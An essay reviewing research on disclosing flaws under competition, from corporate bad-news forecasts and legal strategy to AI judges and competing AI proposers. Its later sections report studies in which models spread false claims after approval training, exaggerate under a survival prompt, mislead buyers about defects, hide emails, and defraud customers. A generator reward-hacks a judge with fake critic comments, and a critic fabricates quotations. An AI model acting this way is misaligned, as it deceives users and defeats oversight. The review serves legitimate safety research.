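Li and Zhang (2014), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, compared 864 pilot firms, whose shares became easier to sell short, with 1,740 other firms. They studied the earnings forecasts that managers chose to publish in the eight quarters before the change and the eight after. A manager can forecast earnings of exactly $1.00 a share or a range such as $0.80 to $1.20, and a wider range is less precise. After the change, pilot firms' share prices fell more sharply when managers forecast bad news. Their bad-news forecasts became about 17% less precise than those of the other firms, while their good-news forecasts didn't change. Pilot firms with poor earnings also wrote annual reports that were harder to read.

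Managers kept forecasting bad news, and their forecasts were no less accurate and no more biased than before. Li and Zhang argue that withholding or falsifying the news would have been too risky, because it could have led to lawsuits and damaged the company's reputation. Vagueness carried less risk. In a survey they cite, some chief financial officers admitted that they tend to be vague when the news is bad.

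In *Short selling and firms' disclosure of bad news*, Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019) used the same rule change and found that pilot firms became more likely than other firms to disclose bad news voluntarily. The effect was stronger for moderately bad news than for extremely bad news, and at companies that faced a high risk of lawsuits or already published forecasts regularly. Good-news forecasts again showed no similar change.

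Pressure seems to make companies more likely to speak but less clear when they do. Clinch and colleagues study whether a company speaks at all, and Li and Zhang study how clearly it speaks, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. In terms of the earlier rule, short sellers who dig up hidden news raise q, the chance of exposure, which favors speaking. But they also make the price fall further when a manager admits bad news, which raises A, the loss from admitting it. A vague forecast is one way to respond to both effects, because the company has spoken and the price may fall less.

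The samples may also explain some of the difference. If the pressure led managers to issue forecasts they would otherwise have withheld, those forecasts were probably vaguer than the rest, which would lower the average precision even if the other managers' forecasts stayed the same. Li and Zhang's analysis allows for lasting differences between companies, but the problem would remain if the same company forecast more often and more reluctantly after 2005.

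Other details in Li and Zhang's results fit the idea that managers learned to be vague. Most of the change came in the second half of the period, and it was larger at companies whose competitors had already become vaguer. It was also larger at companies that few analysts followed, where vague statements were less likely to be questioned.

A later study of the same rule change, *Short selling pressure and year-over-year MD&A modifications* (2022), examined the part of the annual report where managers discuss the company's results. Pilot firms changed this text less from year to year than other companies did. Managers under scrutiny may have preferred to repeat wording that had caused no trouble. But the effect was strongest at companies with moderately good news, so it is poor evidence that companies were hiding something bad.

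For the hospital, these studies suggest that a stronger rival might well lead a proposer to mention its backups, but only in a vague sentence such as "Recovery time may vary depending on the condition of archived data." The head of IT could ask every proposer for the date of its last successful test restore, which is harder to answer vaguely.

### Lawsuits and early warnings

American shareholders often sue when a share price drops suddenly, arguing that managers knew about the problem and kept quiet. This accusation is harder to make against a manager who has already announced the bad news. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner examined the announcements of 93 companies listed on NASDAQ. Managers warned investors of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other earnings results. Without the threat of a lawsuit, managers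 would presumably be keener to announce good news early than bad news.

Good-news forecasts tended to give figures for the year's earnings, while bad-news warnings were often general remarks about the current quarter. Managers gave vague warnings because a lawsuit for concealment is much more likely to penalize silence than imprecision.

It is less clear that warning investors protects a company. In a 1997 follow-up, Skinner found that companies gave early warnings more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. The quarters that led to lawsuits probably had worse news, which made both warnings and lawsuits more likely. He suggested that an early warning mainly makes a lawsuit cheaper to resolve.

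Announcing bad news can also help a company. The American Accounting Association's *How Companies Use Negative Disclosures to Escape a Hostile Takeover* (2022) describes a study of 112 hostile takeover bids between 1997 and 2014. After a bid, other companies in the same industry published more bad-news forecasts and adopted a gloomier tone in calls with investors, apparently to deter takeover bids. Companies with younger or highly paid chief executives, who had more to lose from a takeover, did this more. So a judge can't assume that an unflattering statement is candid without knowing what the speaker wants.

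### Waiting for someone else's bad news

Companies in one industry often issue profit warnings at about the same time. In 2007 Tse and Tucker found that managers speed up their warnings when market conditions are poor, and that good news does not cluster similarly. Shared bad luck explains some of this, but Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, suggest that managers also hold on to bad news until other bad news makes it look better.

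Their model builds on Dye's setting, in which a silent manager may have no news. Suppose investors value a company at $100 a share, and its manager knows the right figure is $90 but says nothing. Then an industry report leads investors to cut their estimate to $80. The manager can now raise the price by disclosing the $90 figure.

Acharya and colleagues show that a bad report prompts a manager to disclose her news only if she could have spoken before the report came out. If she learns her news afterward, the report has no effect on how likely she is to disclose it. The report lowers the value below which managers keep quiet, but it also lowers the values they are likely to find, and the two changes cancel out. When managers have had time to speak, those with good news have already done so. Those still silent when the report arrives are mostly hiding something, and a bad report leads some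 of them to disclose it.

Managers who know that a report is coming have a further reason to wait. If they announce their news now, they lose the chance that a good report will raise the company's price while they stay silent. In the version of the model where managers learn their news at random times, this leads them all to stay silent for a period just before the report.

The hospital's head of IT could see the same pattern. If a hospital across town lost its records in a weekend move, a proposer that had kept quiet about an untested backup might now mention it, because most people would otherwise assume worse. The disclosure would be true and useful, but later than the head of IT needed it. A judge who asks for known flaws before any outside review starts, and again after it, can see which ones were disclosed only the second time.

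### When exposure is almost certain

In a criminal trial, a defendant often knows in advance whether the prosecutor will use a damaging fact. American federal rules let prosecutors use some earlier convictions to suggest that a defendant who testifies should not be believed. Defense lawyers usually ask the judge to rule before the trial on whether a conviction can be used. If the judge excludes it, the jury should never hear of it, and the defense gains nothing by raising it. If the judge allows it, the prosecutor will almost certainly use it, and the handbooks' usual advice to disclose it first applies.

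Maria Ohler's lawyer followed that advice. In 1997 customs inspectors found about 80 pounds of marijuana in a van she was driving from Mexico into California. She had an earlier conviction for possessing methamphetamine, and the judge ruled that the prosecutor could use it if she testified. She testified and told the jury about the conviction herself. The jury found her guilty, and she appealed, arguing that the judge should have kept the conviction out.

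In *Ohler v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a defendant who had told the jury about her own prior conviction could not argue on appeal that the judge was wrong to allow it as evidence. The majority reasoned that both sides in a trial face hard choices, and that the prosecutor might still have decided not to mention the conviction. The dissenting justices thought that she had only been responding to the judge's ruling, and that jurors who first hear of a conviction from the prosecutor may conclude that the defendant was trying to hide it. Washington State's supreme court later refused to follow the decision.

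If defendants lose the right to appeal by revealing an earlier conviction themselves, they have a reason to wait for the prosecutor to reveal it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jury convicts 70% of the time when the prosecutor reveals the conviction and 60% of the time when the defendant does. If one in ten guilty verdicts would be overturned on appeal, a defendant who waits has a 63% chance of a conviction that stands, so going first is still better. If the judge's ruling was so doubtful that one appeal in five would succeed, that chance falls to 56%, and waiting is better. The rule therefore most discourages disclosure by defendants with the strongest grounds for appeal.

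Judges of AI proposals could accidentally discourage disclosure in a similar way. If the head of IT treated any flaw a proposer mentioned as settled, but let proposers dispute flaws their rival raised, a proposer with a good reply would do better to wait for the rival to raise the flaw.

### Confessing only part

People who confess often admit to only part of what they did. In *"I Cheated, but Only a Little"* (2014), Eyal Peer, Alessandro Acquisti and Shaul Shalvi paid people online according to how many coin tosses they said they had predicted correctly, which made it easy to cheat, and then gave them a chance to confess. Many cheaters confessed only in part, especially those who had cheated as much as they could.

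People who confessed to only part of what they had done expected others to believe them more readily than if they had claimed to have done nothing wrong, and they were right. But they felt worse afterward than people who had confessed fully or not at all, which they had not expected. Peer and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people about confessions in everyday life.

A partial confession concerns the very thing the person did wrong, so it differs slightly from the hospital proposer's minor admission about unfamiliar screens. The proposer's equivalent would be to write, "Staff have not tested the backups recently," when nobody has ever tested them. This is harder to catch than silence, since the head of IT now believes that she knows about the backup problem. Guilt may make people less willing to confess partially a second time. A reward based on approval includes no such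 deterrent, and it would favor partial confessions as long as judges found them believable.

Leaving things out isn't always dishonest. Crisis managers interviewed by Claeys and Opgenhaffen (2016) were tempted both to speak first and to keep quiet. According to Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' description of the interviews, one reason for holding back was that little is known at the start of a crisis, so a detailed statement may soon need correcting. Some people don't know at first that they have done anything wrong. The tennis player Maria Sharapova announced in 2016 that she had been taking a substance her doctor had approved, and that she hadn't noticed when the anti-doping authorities banned it.

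Someone managing a crisis gets little credit for a vague confession, but a precise one that turns out to be wrong could be worse. A proposer in the same position can say exactly what it doesn't know. For example, "The maintenance logs show no test restore, but they only go back two years" is specific and safe from later correction, and it helps the head of IT work out whom to ask next.

### How often bad news comes out

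None of these studies measures how often a proposer is candid when a rival might expose its weaknesses, but they give some idea of the range. In Sheth's experiment, senders with a 1 or a 2 revealed it 17% of the time when they were alone and 26% of the time when they had a competitor. Skinner's companies gave early warning of about 25% of their large negative surprises. Silence was still the usual choice in both settings, though the 26% and 25% measure very different things and are probably close only by coincidence.

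The two settings differ in which bad news came out. In Sheth's game, the only penalty for hiding a number was whatever the receiver inferred from the blank, and the worst numbers stayed hidden. In the stock market, where shareholders can sue over concealment, managers were more likely to give early warning of large negative surprises than of other results. If this difference comes from the lawsuits, a penalty for hiding flaws matters most for the ones a judge most needs to know about.

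Penalizing people for leaving out flaws increases how much they disclose more than it improves clarity. In Skinner's study, managers' warnings were vaguer than their good news, and in Li and Zhang's, warnings became even vaguer as the pressure rose. A hospital that penalized proposers for every flaw they left out would probably read much more about its backups, but would have to work harder to find out that nobody had ever tested them.

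## How AI and human judges treat an admitted flaw

Whether training on approval teaches a proposer to admit its flaws depends on how an admission affects the judge's score. The experiments on stealing thunder and two-sided messages tested human judges. But the head of IT may well ask an AI model to read the plans first, and developers often train with AI judges because people are slow and expensive.

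### What AI judges notice

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, where both responses in a pair answer the same request. They had 21 AI judges choose the better response in each pair. In separate queries, each judge decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor or acknowledgment of limitations. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted an attribute judgment only if the judge picked the same response both times.

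The table gives coverage and accuracy for some of these attributes. Coverage is the percentage of pairs in which a judge consistently found more of the attribute in one response, averaged over the judges. Accuracy is the percentage of those pairs in which the dataset also labels that response as better, for the median judge. Random guessing would give 50%. All eight attributes have a positive sign, which means the better response tends to have more of them.

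| Attribute | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 34.9 | 78.8 |
| Calibration | 37.7 | 75.2 |
| Confidence | 47.2 | 65.2 |
| Specificity | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| Forcefulness | 51.0 | 60.3 |
| Verbosity | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Hedging | 35.1 | 54.3 |

In about 585 of every 1,000 pairs where one response clearly acknowledged more limitations, that response was labeled the preferred one. This advantage is smaller than the one for specificity, slightly smaller than the one for forcefulness, and almost the same as the one for wordiness. Longer responses have more room for caveats, so length may explain some of the advantage. The comparisons are rough because each attribute has its own set of usable pairs.

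The labels behind the 58.5 come from human raters, other AI models and benchmark designers, not from the 21 judges, so the figure does not show that AI judges reward admissions. To study the judges' own choices, Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments. Acknowledgment of limitations has a weight of 1.04, where the average attribute has 1, compared with 0.59 for specificity and 0.42 for forcefulness. Admissions therefore seem to matter to AI judges at least as much as most other qualities. But these weights are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether an admission helped or hurt.

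AI judges agree much more often on whether a response admits a flaw than on whether it is right. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 93% of the time on which one acknowledged more limitations, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate. This favors a proposer that makes a minor admission. Any AI judge will notice that the weekend plan mentions unfamiliar screens, but judges may well disagree on whether the plan is sound.

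### Deleting the limitations

Scientific papers allow a more direct test, because researchers usually state the limitations of their own work and an experimenter can delete them. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, did this with 21 public papers. One AI model marked the passages where researchers admitted a weakness, reported a failure or restricted a claim, and another checked its choices. Guo then deleted these passages, typically about 1,300 characters. Because length alone might affect the score, Guo compared each edited paper with a version that was missing a similar amount of background text instead.

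Three AI reviewers estimated where each version of a paper would rank among all submissions to a conference, from 0 to 100. Two GPT models ranked papers 1.1 points lower on average without the limitations, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked them 1.4 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude rated the same four papers as worth accepting with or without the limitations.

Admitting limitations therefore barely lowered these papers' scores, if at all. The margins of error allow for an average drop of at most 0.1 points with the GPT models and 0.8 with Claude, or a gain of up to 2.5 and 4 points. Newer Claude models listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older version. This looks similar to O'Keefe's result for advertising, where admitting a drawback made the advertiser more credible but not more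 persuasive.

I don't expect the result to hold for the untested backups. Researchers choose which limitations to state and have good reason to leave out any that would get the paper rejected, so Guo mostly measured the effect of admitting flaws that researchers thought were safe to admit. A reviewer can also often spot a paper's weaknesses from its methods and results, even when the passage admitting them has been deleted. But if the proposer deletes the sentence about the backups, the head of IT has no other way to find out.

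### Plain wording and hedged wording

How a proposer words an admission may matter more than whether it makes one. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write a confident and an unconfident version of each of 504 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, keeping the findings the same. The unconfident versions had about 14 hedges, such as "may" and "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with fewer than one in the confident versions.

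All six AI reviewers tended to score the confident versions higher. The preference was most lopsided for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the unconfident version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their unconfident one. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the confident version higher for 36% of the papers and the unconfident version higher for 27%. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested.

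This fits with Guo's result, because an admission doesn't have to contain a hedge. "Nobody has ever tested restoring these records from backup" is a plain statement, and it tells the head of IT more than "The restore procedure may not have undergone full testing in every respect." If AI judges mark down hedges, they give proposers a reason to prefer the plainer, more useful version.

A judge who dislikes hedges also gives a proposer a reason to write "the move will finish by Monday" when "should" would be more accurate. This discourages the proposer from admitting that it isn't sure, which for many plans is the most important thing to admit. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since the unconfident versions had nine times as many hedges as the original papers. An automatic check also found that these versions kept slightly less of the original meaning, so the reviewers may have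 been reacting in part to weaker claims.

### Reviews that repeat the proposer's own list

An admission can also change what the judge looks at. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared the limitations listed in 500 papers with the criticisms in human and AI reviews. GPT-4o's reviews matched the lists 4.5 times as closely as the human reviews did. Three other models of the time also repeated the stated limitations more than people did.

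One example is a paper on NEFTune, a method for training chatbots. In its limitations section, the researchers admit that they relied on one main benchmark, did not fully test the larger models, used fixed settings and did not know why the method worked. An AI review of the paper listed all four as weaknesses, described them at greater length and raised little else.

Ye and colleagues point out that researchers could exploit this by disclosing trivial or easily fixed flaws. The AI reviewer would present those as the main weaknesses, and the researchers would have replies ready, much as a proposer can use inoculation to prepare a judge for a rival's objection. In the hospital's case, the weekend plan would mention the unfamiliar screens, and an AI judge would name them in its summary as the plan's main drawback. A head of IT who read only the summary would have no reason to ask about the backups.

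The study measured overlap, not whether papers that disclosed trivial flaws got better scores or were accepted more often. The researchers also didn't plant trivial limitations to see whether serious criticisms disappeared. Human reviewers may also have seen no point in repeating what a paper already said. Guo's experiment offers a weak check. If stated limitations had been displacing harsher criticism, deleting them should have lowered the scores. The scores fell by only about a point, which could be chance.

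Papers' stated limitations leave a lot out. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, used an AI model to extract limitations from 2,700 papers at another large conference and from their reviews. The papers stated six or seven each on average, and the reviews added another 10 to 12. Several reviewers contributed to each total, and some of the added limitations will be minor or mistaken, but a judge who only repeated the stated ones would still miss many others.

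Al Azher and colleagues suggest dividing the search for a paper's limitations among several AI models. One extracts the limitations the paper states, while others look for unstated ones by examining its methods, reading it as an outside reviewer would, and checking related papers. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, the full system covered 15.5% more of the known limitations than a single prompt did. The head of IT could similarly have one AI model list the flaws a plan admits and another look for flaws in the plan without seeing that list.

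To make a harmless admission, a proposer would also need to know which flaws judges forgive. In Guo's data, AI reviewers complained about limited scope more often in favorable reviews than in unfavorable ones, and about evaluation methods more often in unfavorable ones. So admitting that a plan covers only the main hospital site might be safer than admitting that nobody has tested the restore. Training a proposer on approval could teach it this difference without anyone intending it.

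### What an opponent adds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how judges respond when they also hear from a rival. The five experiments involved 507 people. Participants chose between two opposing statements about a little-known subject in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, then chose again.

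Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. Another group heard from a single AI advocate, which might be defending the false statement, and their accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and it finished only modestly above that level. Still, the single advocate made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a poor outcome for a head of IT who hears only from the person proposing the weekend plan.

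Most AI judges did not gain from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The hospital's situation is closer to that, since no AI judge could know from its training whether anyone had tested the backups.

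When groups of people voted after a debate, with more weight for confident votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain from voting. The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false belief about the subject and let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). A hospital that wants several AI judges should therefore use different models.

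Under their instructions, the debaters were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their assigned statement, and winning was the main objective. The experiment therefore shows how an opponent's arguments affect a judge when neither debater may concede its statement. It can't show whether admitting a weak point would have helped a debater win more often or helped its judge be right more often.

### Human findings still to test on AI judges

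The table lists findings about people from earlier sections and the closest test on AI judges in the studies above.

| Finding about people | Closest test on AI judges |
|---|---|
| A flaw does less damage if the speaker reveals it before an opponent does | None |
| Mentioning a drawback helps slightly if the speaker answers it and hurts slightly otherwise | Guo deleted stated limitations, answered or not, with no clear effect |
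| Only specific confessions protect a reputation for honesty | Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that hedged wording lowers scores, but did not study admissions separately |
| A trivial flaw can make a product more attractive | None |
| Partial confessions are more believable than denials | None |
| An accusation of manipulation cancels the benefit of going first | None |

The first gap is the most important. Researchers could fill it by writing a few hundred plans like the weekend move, each with one serious flaw, and showing AI judges the three versions that Williams and colleagues used in their mock trials, in which the flaw goes unmentioned, the rival reveals it, or the proposer admits it first. Using AI judges would make it cheap to run the experiment on a much larger scale. A fourth version, in which the proposer admits only a trivial flaw before the rival reveals the serious one,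 would test whether minor admissions distract judges.

The answer might not hold for long, though. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, review the same 183 randomly chosen papers. The older version rated 62% worth accepting and the newer one 10%. Judges that differ this much on whole papers may also treat an admitted flaw differently, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new judge.

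## What AI systems do when they compete for approval or face a critic

Researchers have trained or prompted AI systems to win a judge's approval, then checked how honest the systems were, to see what proposers learn from that approval. In the simplest setup, two systems each make a case to an audience and neither can respond to the other. The hospital's decision would work this way if the head of IT read both the weekend plan and the slow plan, and neither proposer could comment on the other's.

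### Competing when nobody can reply

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up this kind of contest for sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages from the same real source material, such as a description of an electronic product, a candidate's biography or a news story. Twenty people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, then chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither message could respond to the other, so nobody could point out a false claim.

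The trained models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models instructed to stay truthful. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model's messages beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. The last two columns show the percentage of messages in which an AI checker, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

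| Task | Model | Gain in approval (points) | False messages before training (%) | False messages after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The gain in approval carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

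The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive pitches by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the three checks found the same rate of deception, 2.54%, for the untrained and the trained model.

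Qwen's social media posts are a clearer case, because false claims nearly tripled and all three checks showed a similar jump. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story gave at least 78. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they grew more popular, so training on approval does not always reward falsehood. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, disinformation in the election statements didn't rise on average.

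The checker looked for false or misleading claims, so its results are little evidence about omissions. Before training, one pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material, which El and Zou treat as avoiding a misstatement. After training, one version praised its "high-quality materials" and another praised its silicone, which the product description never mentions. By the same standard, a proposer that never mentioned the backups would count as honest, and one that wrote "nightly backups protect the records throughout" might not.

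### Rivals that can read each other's proposals

In *Moloch's Bargain*, nobody could object to a false claim. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) let rivals object and still found that competition made answers worse. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same question over several rounds, and each could read everything the others had proposed. In the competitive version, the researchers told each model in the prompt that there would be one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform." They did not train the models, so the differences come from the prompt alone.

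An AI grader scored the proposals for "over-competition," which combines exaggerated claims about one's own work, alarmist language, insults to opponents and flattery. The average score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on hard search questions with a definite answer. The table shows how the quality of the answers changed. The last column shows the results when a neutral judge also commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and novelty after every round.

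| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Factual accuracy fell sharply on questions with no single right answer, even though the models could see each other's proposals and could have used them to correct mistakes. The fair judge restored some of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on the search questions fell further. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

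After each debate, the researchers told every model that it had lost and asked whether the rules or its own strategy explained its over-competitive behavior. Gemini cited its own strategy every time, while o3 and Grok-4 cited the rules in more than 85% of cases. These answers are poor evidence of candor because the question assumed that the model had behaved badly. The models also answered after the contest, when an admission could no longer affect the result.

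A plan for moving patient records falls between the two kinds of task. There is a definite answer to whether the timetable leaves time to switch back, but whether the hospital should accept the risk is a matter of judgment. If the pattern holds, rivals would exaggerate most where the head of IT finds their claims hardest to check.

### AI sellers asked about defects

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models as sellers with no rival. Each seller had a product's true features, marketing claims and known defects, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. A program compared every answer with the product's record and marked it accurate, misleading or false. Of the 15 products, five had no defects, five had one or two notable flaws, and five had several severe ones.

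Sellers gave misleading or false answers more often when the product was worse. This effect was 3.3 times as large as that of the next largest factor, how the prompt framed the seller's job. Telling the seller that it would earn 100 points per sale, and that this was its main measure of performance, made hardly any difference. All six models largely complied when the prompt forbade manipulation. El and Zou's models drifted toward false claims despite such an instruction, but they had been trained on approval, unlike the sellers in this test.

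The sellers with the most to disclose were the least reliable when asked, which is bad for a judge. Asking is still better than not asking. When the head of IT asks about the last test restore, the proposer must either admit the weakness or give a false or evasive answer, and she can check a false answer against the logs.

Zaman and colleagues also ran a task that is closer to withholding information. A model sorted 20 emails for a product manager, with instructions that discouraged it from passing on messages about one topic, such as billing complaints. When given permission to hide these messages, Llama 3.3 hid important ones 72 percentage points more often than important messages on other topics, while Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid them. Llama's gap was still about 20 points when it was instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions.

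A hospital could not use one of these tests to pick an honest proposer, because across five of the tasks, a model's manipulation ranking in one barely predicted its ranking in another (an average correlation of 0.055). Models that ranked higher for manipulation in the debate task even tended to rank lower in the sales task.

The clearest effect of a penalty appeared in a bargaining task, where two agents divided 100 tokens according to how much each said it valued them. When the expected penalty for overstating that value made lying a losing strategy, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama, the only one that doesn't, hardly changed. This supports the earlier argument that a penalty for concealment can change what a proposer reveals, at least when the proposer works out what the penalty means for it.

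### AI experts and their customers

A patient often can't tell whether a treatment was necessary, even afterward. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market with this kind of uncertainty and had GPT-5.1 play every role. Four experts competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which.

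The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved both big and small problems. The cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. Customers paid the expert either way but gained 10 only if the treatment worked. Customers who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one when the customer didn't need it, or charging the expensive price for the cheap treatment.

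In theory, with no rules, competition pushes the price down to 3 and every expert gives the cheap treatment. That treatment works half the time, so the customer gains 2 on average. GPT-5.1's markets often did worse. When customers and experts met only once, many customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most of them in, but experts kept defrauding them unless told to care about fairness or overall welfare. Customers looked at how low prices were and ignored which treatment earned the expert more. Letting customers recognize an expert who had cheated them before had small and inconsistent effects.

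Competition in this market lowered the price but did not make the experts honest. Experts could not tell a customer what another expert had done, so this is another case of rivalry without exposure. A rule that let customers see which treatment they had received did no better than having no rule, although in theory it should have doubled the market's total income from 12 to 24.

A liability rule worked better because it required the expert to solve the customer's problem. Customers then entered the market, and nobody with a big problem got the cheap treatment. Experts could still overcharge or sell the expensive treatment to someone who didn't need it. A similar rule for the hospital would require whoever moves the records to guarantee that staff can restore them. The proposer would then have a reason to test the backups, whether or not it mentioned them to the head of IT.

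### Adding a trained critic

Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent would expose what a judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this during training. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. The task was a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to play both the generator, which answers, and the critic. Each round of training went as follows:

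1. The generator reads a question, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model that doesn't change during training, reads all of this and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct. It does so eight times.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six verdicts favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

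The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one version with the judge but no critic, and another whose reward came directly from the correct answers.

Accuracy on questions the model had not trained on peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. The version rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is modest, and the researchers put more weight on what happened later in training. Without the critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability makes the critic more useful to a hospital than a two-point gain would imply, because a hospital has no answer key for its plans and so can't tell when to stop training.

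Without a critic, the generator inserted comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible after lunch if she has already typed letter 8 of 9. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or she might have typed it already, so the correct answer is 704. The generator also wrote that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge could follow every step, and the judge approved the solution.

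The generator's prompt warned that an opponent would examine its solution for errors. The version without a critic seems to have used the same prompt, since its solutions mention that opponent. If so, the warning alone did little, and the improvement came from a critic that could lower the generator's reward.

Kenton and colleagues also tried competition without criticism. They showed the judge two solutions to the same question and rewarded the one it preferred, much as the head of IT compares two plans. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

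### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic's reward also depends on the judge, so the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early experiments with no limit on length, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques over a set length, and they tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They expect that a critic would usually learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction, but they note that a short critique leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

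Even with the limit, the critic didn't become an honest reviewer. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and warned it against misleading the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way under a prompt that asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution. It learned to make useful objections about steps the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of questions, which usually didn't help.

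The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the generator's solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply helped, and training with the weaker judge then produced nearly as much accuracy as training with the normal judge did without a reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

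Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point to a key difference between the experiments. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the Wells team to limit how much the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains the misleading critics, and the two experiments also used different models.

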